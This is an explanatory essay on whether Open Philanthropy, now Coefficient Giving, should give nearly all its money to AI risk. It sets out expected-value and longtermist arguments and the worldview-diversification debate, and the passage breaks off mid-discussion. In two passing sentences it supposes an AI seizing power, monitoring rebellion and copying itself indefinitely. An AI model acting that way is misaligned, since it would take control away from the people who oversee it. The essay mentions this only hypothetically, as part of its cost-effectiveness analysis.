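# Should nearly all philanthropic money go to AI risk? The expected-value argument against splitting funds between causes

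## How Open Philanthropy divides its money between causes

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from one married couple and goes to largely unrelated problems, including the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics, malaria, the cost of housing in American cities, and the treatment of hens on factory farms. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

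Berger says the mission is to help others as much as possible with the resources available. This raises the question of why Open Philanthropy should fund all of these problems if a dollar does far more good on one of them than on the rest. Some critics think AI risk is such a problem, and that nearly all the money should go to reducing it.

### The terms of the dispute

The critics' case relies on *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives. By this measure, the riskier grant ranks above one that is certain to save 90 lives, even though it will probably save nobody.

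Donors also have to consider *marginal cost-effectiveness*, which is the good done by the next dollar given to a cause, as opposed to the average dollar. Suppose a charity's first million dollars buys mosquito nets for the villages with the most malaria, and its second million would buy nets for villages with much less. Economists call this fall in the good done by each additional dollar *diminishing returns*. A donor deciding whether to give the second million should ignore how much good the first million did.

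*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered virus that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that never ends. Open Philanthropy has more often written about "global catastrophic risks", which also include disasters from which humanity would recover.

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration in choosing what to do, or, in the strong version, the decisive one. A longtermist comparing preventing a thousand deaths this year with slightly lowering the chance of human extinction counts, as part of the benefit of lowering that chance, all the people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

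### Where the money comes from

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a research group that recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve per dollar. GiveWell's partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The partnership began in late 2011 as GiveWell Labs, according to the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways of helping others). The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019. Berger attributed the latest name, Coefficient Giving, to the organisation's "growing multidonor orientation". Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the 2025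 total, more than double their contribution the year before.

Good Ventures is still by far the largest source of money. It has no staff of its own, and Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile of the couple, put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's holdings at roughly another $10 billion. The couple want to give away the vast majority of this money as fast as they can, but that has been hard because the fortune keeps growing. A small part of it comes from Moskovitz's 2021 investment in the AI company Anthropic. In early 2025 the couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any return back into philanthropy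 and dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Staff research informs how Open Philanthropy divides its money. When it described its method in January 2018, Open Philanthropy expected interested employees to enter their own figures for the key moral and factual questions and then discuss where they differed. The two funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision, so an argument that nearly everything should go to AI risk mainly has to persuade them.

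### Worldviews and buckets

The reasoning behind the split goes back to *Worldview Diversification* (2016), a post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, led it for years and left in 2024. The post starts from a comparison between helping people and helping hens that more research seemed unlikely to settle. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, one dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for every cent.

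Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a human's will conclude that the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. Someone who values the human year a hundred times more highly will still conclude that they do 100 times as much. But someone who believes that chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way will conclude that the campaigns do no good at all. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right relative value of a hen's year would fall in the narrow range where the two do about the same amount of good per dollar. So one is probably a far better use of money than the other, but people who agree on all the facts about cages and nets can still disagree about which one it is.

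Karnofsky said such people differ in *worldview*, meaning a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview is broader than a moral theory because it mixes beliefs about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses. He found these hard to separate in practice, which is a problem because the standard ways of handling uncertainty about facts do not carry over easily to uncertainty about morality.

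Open Philanthropy found several worldviews plausible and chose to put significant resources behind each of them, an approach Karnofsky called *worldview diversification*. He added that the shares need not be equal, and he did not specify any in the 2016 post.

The January 2018 post described a mechanism, starting with what Open Philanthropy called the "default approach", in which a funder scores every grant on one common scale. The funder accounts for moral uncertainty by assigning probabilities. For example, a funder might think there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. The chicken's expected moral weight is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5% of a human's. Helping 300,000 chickens is therefore worth as much as helping 1,500 people, so the funder would choose it over a grant that helps 1,000 people. Helping 100,000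 chickens is worth as much as helping 500 people, so the funder would choose the grant that helps 1,000 people instead.

Open Philanthropy thought that scoring all grants in the same terms would probably put effectively all its money behind a single worldview. It wanted to avoid this for reasons ranging from fairness between worldviews to the practical value of having experts in many fields. It planned instead to divide its capital into *buckets*, each reserved for one worldview, which staff would spend by that worldview's own standard. Each bucket would also have its own test for whether to make a grant now or save the money for later, so the organisation gave up the single benchmark it had used before.

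The post named three worldviews as especially important:

- A *long-termist* worldview, which places very high value on the long-term future and judges a grant by how far it improves civilization's long-run prospects.
- A *near-termist, human-centric* worldview, which judges a grant by how much it improves human lives over a relatively short time and leaves animals out.
- A *near-termist, animal-inclusive* worldview, which looks at the same short period but gives animals significant moral weight. Open Philanthropy had in mind at least 1% of a human's weight for most of the fish, birds and mammals that it saw good opportunities to help.

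Some buckets could fall outside these categories. For various practical reasons, Open Philanthropy also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for public policy work and scientific research.

Open Philanthropy expected that the long-termist buckets would together probably get the largest allocation, at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the near future meant the charities that GiveWell recommends. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial amount, but Open Philanthropy left open whether that amount would grow. These were rough expectations for the next one to five years that "could still easily change".

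The long-termist share was also never only for AI. Open Philanthropy believed that reducing global catastrophic risks was some of the most promising work by the long-termist standard, and it mentioned pandemic preparedness, better decision-making and international peace as other candidates. A donor also doesn't need to be a longtermist to care about AI, since anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years has reason to worry about people alive today.

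### What each cause receives now

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown very fast. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A recent $160 million grant for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is its largest ever for AI safety. Its smaller biosecurity programme, which works to prevent engineered and natural pandemics, has grown similarly, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September.

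Berger had not expected this. In his March 2026 letter, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time founding new organisations that could absorb more money later. The letter's figure of $157 million for AI safety in 2025 is lower than the $351 million because it covers only the technical AI safety team's grants, while the larger figure also includes security and fieldbuilding.

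Coefficient Giving also sharply increased its giving to global health, so these numbers alone are not enough to conclude that it was moving toward the critics' position. At the end of 2025 it had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July it raised the sum to $1 billion, an increase that would nearly double its total commitments to those recommendations over the previous decade.

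Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the reasons for the increase. The main one was that Coefficient Giving expected far more philanthropic money within a few years, from Good Ventures and others. If so, it makes sense to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives now, before other donors do, and to give charities time to grow. Progress in AI was a secondary reason. If people manage the arrival of very powerful AI safely, the world may become so much richer that it needs less charity for global health, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Tuna and Moskovitz had also long wanted to give faster.

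Some of the expected money would come from the AI industry. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. No one knows how much of this will reach global health, or when. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in July that the future funding behind its decision might never arrive.

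Coefficient Giving described the July increase as a one-off surge, and used the phrase again in September in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). It has since extended and enlarged the surge. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the 2026 money, that makes $4.5 billion over three years.

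The AI and GiveWell figures for 2026, each around $1 billion, measure different things, so they do not show that the money is split evenly. The AI figure counts commitments, including some grants that pay out over several years. The GiveWell figure is an allocation, and by the end of November Coefficient Giving had funded only 30 grants from GiveWell's list in 2026, worth about $373.4 million. Both figures are also incomplete, because GiveWell's recommendations are one part of a larger portfolio in global health and wellbeing, and the description of the AI category does not mention the organisation's policy work in Washington. Coefficient Giving reported that farm animal welfare is growing "significantly" as well, but gave no amount. A total for all causes in 2026 will not be available until the end of the year, so any percentage for AI would be unreliable.

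One year's grants also can't confirm or refute the 2018 expectation, which was about a share of all the capital the couple would ever make available, most of which they had not yet spent. Forbes India reported that global health had received the largest share of their giving up to the time of the *Change agents* profile. Long-termist causes could still receive the majority in the end if enough of the later money goes to them. The 2026 commitments show only that the funder is expanding several programmes at once. Berger wrote in March that it still faced some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", though it also tries to equalize the return on the last dollar within causes and sometimes between them.

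On 26 October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation announced, in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), that it would receive any equity that Coefficient Giving obtains by investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient Giving makes these investments because some important safety work happens inside companies. Its new standard practice is to pass the shares on immediately, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the firms it funds. This is meant to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent. The commitment does not change the grant budget for AI safety. It will produce no cash for some time, and its eventual value depends on how the companies fare.

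## The argument for giving nearly everything to AI risk, premise by premise

Critics who think that Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations should have gone to AI instead rely on what we can call the *maximizing argument*. It has six premises:

1. The future could hold vastly more value than the present.
2. Value adds up across lives, and a life counts for the same amount whichever century it falls in.
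3. Money can lower existential risk by more than a negligible amount.
4. Money lowers existential risk most cheaply when it goes to AI.
5. The returns on AI spending do not fall fast enough to close the gap with other causes.
6. A donor should maximize expected value.

If all six are true, a donor should give nearly everything to reducing AI risk.

If N more people will live if humanity avoids a catastrophe, and a grant lowers the probability of that catastrophe by p, the grant is worth N × p lives in expectation. Premises 1 and 2 imply that N is enormous, so the product can be large even when p is tiny. Under premises 3 and 4, p is above zero and higher for AI than for other risks. Premises 5 and 6 extend the argument from one good grant to a whole budget.

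### How many lives are at stake

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed ten trillion (10¹³) stars with ten billion (10¹⁰) people around each, or 10²³ people alive at once. If each person lives for about a century, every second's delay in settling those stars means that more than 10¹³ fewer people will ever live.

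Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should focus all their efforts on reducing existential risk rather than on speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

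Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument works without space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, there is room for 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), for example from 10% to 9.999999%, would then do as much good as saving 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million people.

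Bostrom also gave a far larger estimate, 10⁵² lives, for a future in which most minds run on computers. Even if this number has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰). An error of a factor of ten billion is easy to miss in numbers this large, and correcting it doesn't change his conclusion.

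A more serious problem is that 10¹⁶ is the number of people who could live on Earth, and a donor should use the expected number instead. Even if humanity survives this century, something else may destroy it in the next. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years and otherwise dies out fairly soon. The expected number is then about 10¹⁴, and Bostrom's tiny cut in risk is worth a million lives instead of 100 million.

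The philosopher David Thorstad attacks premise 1 along these lines. He argues that the expected number of future people is much lower than longtermists estimate, partly because preventing one extinction does not prevent the next (summarized in Mathers 2025, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*). Longtermists can answer with the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there.

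In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021; also in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) work with the expected number of future lives. If civilization stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, 10¹⁴ lives are still to come. If biological humans fill the Milky Way, the number is 10³⁶. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number, while a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it. The expected number therefore depends mostly on the largest future that a person gives any real chance.

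Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also sympathize with readers who don't want the case to depend on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, so they add a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. An earlier draft, which the blog post *Against longtermism* quotes, used 10¹⁵ as the main estimate. That estimate later rose a billionfold, while the assumed effect of AI spending stayed the same.

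### Why the lives have to add up

A donor who discounts future lives can accept all of these numbers and still reject the argument. On the restricted estimate, about 10⁸ lives begin each year. At a discount of 1% a year, the total for all future years is 10⁸ ÷ 0.01 = 10¹⁰, one ten-thousandth of the undiscounted number. Larger future populations add little to this total because they arrive later. After 10,000 years, the discount has reduced the value of a life by a factor of more than 10⁴³, which more than offsets the number of people in a full galaxy.

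Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold even with some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero discount rate "near-essential" to their argument and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it, which is arithmetically correct if the rate is constant. They add that almost all moral philosophers favour a zero rate, although only 38% of the economists in a survey of specialists agreed.

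Premise 2 also requires that small benefits to very many people can outweigh a large benefit to a few. Under some moral theories they cannot, and we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache. These theories pose a problem for the premise because a grant that lowers extinction risk improves each future person's prospects only by a tiny amount. In a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Karri Heikkinen argues that the conflict between such theories and strong longtermism is deep, and that longtermists would do better to argue against the theories than to modify their own view.

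On *person-affecting* views, we should make people better off but have no general reason to bring more people into existence. Bostrom worked out what follows from such views if nobody now alive will survive to see the stars settled. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. Preventing it would still be very important, but it would no longer take priority over everything else.

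This objection is weaker against AI than against asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI that seizes power might go on to build a large and long-lasting civilization that includes conscious digital minds. A vast future population would then exist whatever we do, and work on AI safety would improve those lives rather than increase their number. Most person-affecting views can value that. This answer depends on the AI surviving us and on its minds being conscious. It also doesn't address the problem that some moral theories may share no unit of value with utilitarianism, in which case their values can't be added together.

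### What $100 buys

Most of what people do today makes no predictable difference in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill call the claim that this is true of all our actions the "washing-out hypothesis". They reply that the world could enter certain states that last for an extremely long time, such as extinction or rule by a superintelligent AI, which could copy itself indefinitely and monitor every possible rebellion. An action that changes the chance of entering such a state therefore has effects that don't wash out.

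They then estimate how much spending would reduce that chance. They write that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and they use 0.1% for this century to be conservative. They assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On these figures, $1 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1% = 10⁻⁵, which is 10⁻¹² for every $100. With 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 therefore does as much good as saving 100 people. For comparison, they say that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

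They make the same calculation for three other ways of reducing risk:

| Spending | Cut in risk per $100 | Lives per $100, main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| NASA's Spaceguard Survey of asteroids, up to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Stronger health systems, against pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
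| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, AI is the only opportunity still open that does better than nets. Spaceguard did about twice as well, but NASA has already spent that money. Yet the figures for AI have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The 0.1% is at least lower than experts' estimates, but the 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, and they do not derive it from anything.

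On the restricted estimate, $100 for AI is worth 100 lives and $100 for nets is worth 0.025, a factor of 4,000. AI therefore still beats nets if $1 billion averts only one catastrophe in 100,000 instead of one in 100. But with the 1% annual discount, N falls ten-thousandfold, and $100 for AI is worth only 0.01 lives, less than the same amount spent on nets.

Greaves and MacAskill describe pessimistic inputs that would also reverse the result: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe from AI, and $1 billion removing 0.001% of that chance. AI spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They think it unreasonable to accept all three together, but acknowledge that this is contentious.

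A commenter on the EA Forum post *Strong longtermism is simply correct* objects that what holds for a whole class of actions may not hold for a particular one. It may be overconfident to deny that *some* way of spending money would lower extinction risk, but a donor has to pick a specific grant and estimate its value, including the chance that the estimate is badly wrong. Critics of premise 3 have their strongest case here. Some go further and argue that there are limits on how much probability anyone should assign to having so vast an effect.

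### Why AI and not another risk

Published estimates put AI near the top of the list of dangers. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer for existential risk from human-level AI was 5%. They also cite a 2017 study that used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years, with results ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They set aside the method with the highest results as flawed and average the other two, which gives about 1 in 22,000. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war ends humanity in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020). His estimate for a collision with an asteroid more than 10 km across is 1 in 150 million, and most such collisions would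 probably not kill everyone.

These estimates all date from 2021 or earlier, and they don't measure quite the same thing. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's discussion of AI mostly concerns a system that seizes control of the future. AI could also make nuclear war more likely by unsettling military strategy, and that danger could be counted as either AI risk or nuclear risk.

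Bostrom gave a general reason to expect the largest risks to be man-made. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to drive us extinct in the next hundred, but we have no such record of surviving new technologies.

But the value of a dollar depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the dollar removes, so money can do more good against a smaller risk. The figures in the table imply that Spaceguard was dealing with a roughly 1 in 140 million chance of extinction, several thousand times smaller than the pandemic risk. It still lowered extinction risk more per dollar than the pandemic spending would, because the whole asteroid survey had cost only $71 million by 2012.

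Much of AI's lead comes from assumptions about cost. In the table, AI spending lowers risk about 5,000 times as much per dollar as pandemic spending. The difference between the risks themselves (0.1% against 1 in 22,000) accounts for a factor of about 22. The rest comes from assuming that removing 1% of the risk costs $250 billion for pandemics and only $1 billion for AI. The $250 billion is the cost of strengthening health systems in general, at the extreme upper end of expectations, while the AI money is "carefully targeted". If targeted biosecurity work could also remove 1% of the pandemic risk for $1 billion, AI would lead by a factor of 22, which leaves much less room for error. If, at that same cost, the pandemic risk were 1 in 50, biosecurity would lead by a factor of 20.

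Comparing AI with nuclear war is harder still. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000, equals the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use for AI, and they don't estimate what it costs to lower the nuclear risk. If the two risks are equal, the choice between them depends on how much of each a dollar removes. Someone who accepts the higher expert estimates for AI has a much better case for premise 4, but premises 1 to 3 alone would support spreading money across existential risks as strongly as giving it to AI.

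### From the next dollar to nearly every dollar

A funder with billions also has to know how much good the *last* dollar would do. If the first dollar spent on AI risk does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets, the marginal returns on AI spending have to fall 4,000-fold before a donor trying to do the most good gives anything to nets. On the main estimate of future lives, they have to fall 40-trillion-fold. Until then, each dollar kept for nets would do more good if spent on AI risk.

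Greaves and MacAskill themselves think that returns probably diminish fairly strongly. They also call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument. In 2021 they cited Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation with a key focus on AI risk, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. Their paper estimates the effect of $1 billion, which Coefficient Giving now expects to commit in a single year. Premise 5 is about the billions after that, whose effect the paper does not estimate.

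The argument also depends on how much other people spend on reducing the risk. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill agreed that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than other work on the far future, which makes progress easier but leaves the work less neglected. He noted that the US government values a life at about $10 million when it assesses how much its citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. At that value, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American. If governments start spending anything close to this, a philanthropist's next dollar will achieve less.

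In 2016, Karnofsky relied on diminishing returns to defend Open Philanthropy's split between causes. He guessed that giving ten times as much to causes such as AI would accomplish only about twice as much. But he conceded that if one worldview points to opportunities that are orders of magnitude better than the others, this "likely outweighs the issue of diminishing returns."

He also stated the critics' objection. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, he wrote, even a 1–10% chance that it is right implies that a funder can do much more good by focusing on it. A 1% chance of doing 10,000 times as much good is worth 100 times as much in expectation (0.01 × 10,000), and a 10% chance is worth 1,000 times as much. By this reasoning, a funder who thinks the case for AI risk is probably wrong could still have to give it nearly everything.

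Karnofsky also accepted the attitude to risk that this depends on. Open Philanthropy aimed to be *risk neutral*, meaning that it cared only about the expected amount of good, because a foundation that accomplishes nothing suffers no special penalty like the bankruptcy an investor risks by putting everything into one company. It had in effect accepted most of premise 6.

He didn't accept the 10,000, however. He knew of people who would focus on the far future even if there were a greater than 99% chance that the arguments for doing so were misguided, and he thought this left them no realistic chance of changing their minds. He was also uncertain about how to model expected value, and when he took that into account, he tended to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value". He admitted that this was hard to model formally. His view is also very hard to reconcile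 with Greaves and MacAskill's figures, where even the restricted estimate leaves a gap of 4,000, and a critic can fairly ask how he closed it.

Other opponents reject premise 6 directly. Some think it leads to *fanaticism*, in which a tiny probability of a vast good outweighs any modest good that is certain. Others hold that a donor may reasonably prefer to be confident of making some difference, or that a donor who gives weight to several worldviews should divide the budget as if advocates of each had bargained over it, with a cap on each worldview's share.

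### Nearly everything, or only more than now

The six premises support the conclusion that nearly all the money should go to AI risk. The weaker conclusion that AI risk should get more than it does now requires much less. It concerns only the next dollar, so it doesn't depend on premise 5, and AI risk has to beat only the grants it would displace.

Bostrom came closest to the strong conclusion in 2003, when he told standard utilitarians to put all their efforts into reducing existential risk. But he meant every existential risk, not just AI, and in 2013 he offered the same priority only as a rule of thumb. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that civilization's first priority should be to survive. Neither defends the claim that one large foundation should give nearly everything to AI risk.

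Greaves and MacAskill argue that a private donor ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and that someone giving $10,000 won't exhaust the best opportunities, so the whole donation should go to those. (Karnofsky likewise saw no case for worldview diversification by a donor who gives $100,000 a year.) But Greaves and MacAskill conclude only that society should do "a lot more" for the far future than it does now. They aren't sure whether their thesis would still hold if 10% of the world's income already went to such work.

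Greaves and Tarsney (2023) examine this gap in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. According to them, the standard arguments show that reducing a small set of risks is very valuable at the present margin. Many longtermists also believe that there are many ways to improve the far future, and that these will still determine the value of our options after substantial investment. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible. To justify giving nearly everything, a large funder needs either something like the second view or a single cause that could absorb the whole budget.

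The weak conclusion may not depend on the far future. According to a calculation in the EA Forum discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, lowering existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do, even counting only people alive today. One percentage point of 7.8 billion people is 78 million lives, so $234 billion works out to $3,000 per life.

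On Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures, AI spending fails this test. If a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a 0.1% chance of happening, and $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, the money saves an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each. That is about three times the price of saving a life with nets. But if the chance is 5%, the figure from the survey of AI researchers, and $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, the price falls to $250. A donor who cares only about the present generation could then favour AI over nets for the next dollar.

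## Why unequal returns across buckets waste value

If the last dollar spent on one cause does more good than the last dollar spent on another, a funder can do more good with the same budget by moving money from the second cause to the first. Two criticisms of buckets start from this observation. The first is that fixed buckets lead a funder to make contradictory choices, leaving every worldview worse off than it could be. The second is that the funder puts far too low a value on reducing existential risk. Only the second criticism leads to giving nearly everything to AI risk.

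### The equal-returns rule

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget and gives xᵢ dollars to cause i, where they do Vᵢ(xᵢ) units of good. The funder wants to make the sum of all the Vᵢ(xᵢ) as large as possible. Write Vᵢ′(xᵢ) for the marginal value of a dollar in cause i. If V₁′ is larger than V₂′, moving a dollar from cause 2 to cause 1 raises the total by the difference. At the best division no such move is left, so there is some number λ for which:

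- Vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every cause that gets money
- Vᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every cause that gets none

Under the best allocation, the last dollar does the same amount of good in every funded cause, and a cause gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than that.

For example, let the marginal value per million dollars be 12 − 2x units in cause A, 8 − x in cause B and 5 − x in cause C, where x is the millions of dollars the cause already has. With $5 million, the best choice is $3 million for A and $2 million for B, which brings both marginal values down to 6. C gets nothing because even its first dollar would add value at a rate of only 5 units per million. A funder with more than $6.5 million would give some to C. But reserving $1 million of the five for C would lose more than 6 units of value in A and B and produce fewer than 5 in C.

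The rule assumes that returns diminish. If each dollar did more good than the one before, an equal split could satisfy the rule and still be the worst choice. The rule also assumes that we can measure the good done in every cause in the same units. A funder who supports both hens and people needs an exchange rate between benefits to each before applying the rule.

### Exchange rates that change from year to year

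A funder's grants imply an exchange rate between causes even if the funder declines to name one. Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) starts from this point. He considers the simplest kind of bucket, a fixed sum for each cause every year, and acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's scheme is probably more sophisticated.

Suppose the funder pays for 10 units of good A when the same money would have bought 2 units of good B, and also pays for 3 units of B when the same money would have bought 5 of A. These choices make sense only if a unit of A is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of B. The next year, the opportunities change but the two budgets stay the same. If A becomes harder to buy, the funder may pay for 2 units of A when the money could have bought 4 of B. That choice makes sense only if a unit of A is worth more than 2 units of B, although nobody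 has changed their mind about the value of either.

The inconsistency has a cost. Say that in year 1 a marginal $1 million buys 10 units of A or 5 of B, and in year 2 it buys 5 units of A or 10 of B. The funder could move $1 million towards A in year 1 and $1 million towards B in year 2:

| Change | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: move $1 million from B to A | +10 | −5 |
| Year 2: move $1 million from A to B | −5 | +10 |
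| Both years | +5 | +5 |

Each cause gets as much money over the two years as before, but the funder ends up with 5 more units of each good. Economists call a change that helps someone and hurts nobody a *Pareto improvement*. People who care only about A and people who care only about B should both want this change.

The charge of inconsistency therefore doesn't depend on any view about the far future, and it doesn't imply that AI should get everything. A funder could answer it by valuing A and B one for one every year, and might well keep funding both. The maximizing argument also depends on the claim that the correct exchange rate is astronomically high.

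Sempere discusses that claim only in a footnote. In one sense, he writes, reducing existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth almost infinitely more than a year of healthy life, because it is equivalent to so many such years. But a funder can only buy speculative work, whose effect on the risk is very hard to estimate and might be zero or negative, so the ratio between the values of actual grants may be nothing like infinite. He thinks the funder should be consistent whatever the ratio is.

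### Moving money between years instead of between causes

Richard Ngo, replying to Sempere on the EA Forum, pointed out that the same waste can occur with only one worldview if its budget is the same every year. The remedy is to let the staff in charge of each bucket spend more in its good years. In the example, the staff in charge of A would spend $1 million more in year 1 and $1 million less in year 2, and the staff in charge of B would do the opposite. Each good gains the same 5 units, and no money passes between the buckets.

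Sempere called this a good point, and I think it answers the two-year example. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already let each bucket decide when to spend and when to save. Coefficient Giving now says smoothing its global health spending over time probably maximizes impact.

In practice, budgets can't follow the opportunities very closely. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that if funding for animal welfare went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million, it would be very hard to get any organisation up and running. Open Philanthropy had given similar reasons for keeping budgets fairly stable and phasing in large cuts over several years. Stable budgets let specialist staff plan, and the funder doesn't have to compare every grant with its options in all other causes. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years instead. These points are consistent with the equal-returns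 rule, since the value of a dollar in one year can depend on what the cause received the year before. But the estimated gain from moving money has to be large enough to outweigh the disruption.

Tadepalli also noted that the total budget changes, so marginal returns can't stay the same across years. Sempere replied that a funder could equalize the returns it expects, though this would take forecasting that doesn't yet exist.

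Poor estimates are a weaker defence against the charge of inconsistency than they first seem. To find the swap in the table, the funder only needs to know that A's opportunities are better this year than next, and that B's are worse. It can judge each in its own units, without comparing hens with people. Suppose it gets the direction right with probability p, gaining 5 units of each good when it is right and losing 5 of each when it is wrong. The expected gain is then 5p − 5(1 − p) units of each, which is positive whenever p is above one half.

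### What an efficient division has to look like

Ngo's more basic reply was that worldview diversification is a way to combine the preferences of several agents, and that the result shouldn't have to look like maximizing any one function. Sempere answered that Open Philanthropy in effect has a single funder, who would be unlikely to want to pass up Pareto improvements. Ngo said that one person may well subscribe to several worldviews.

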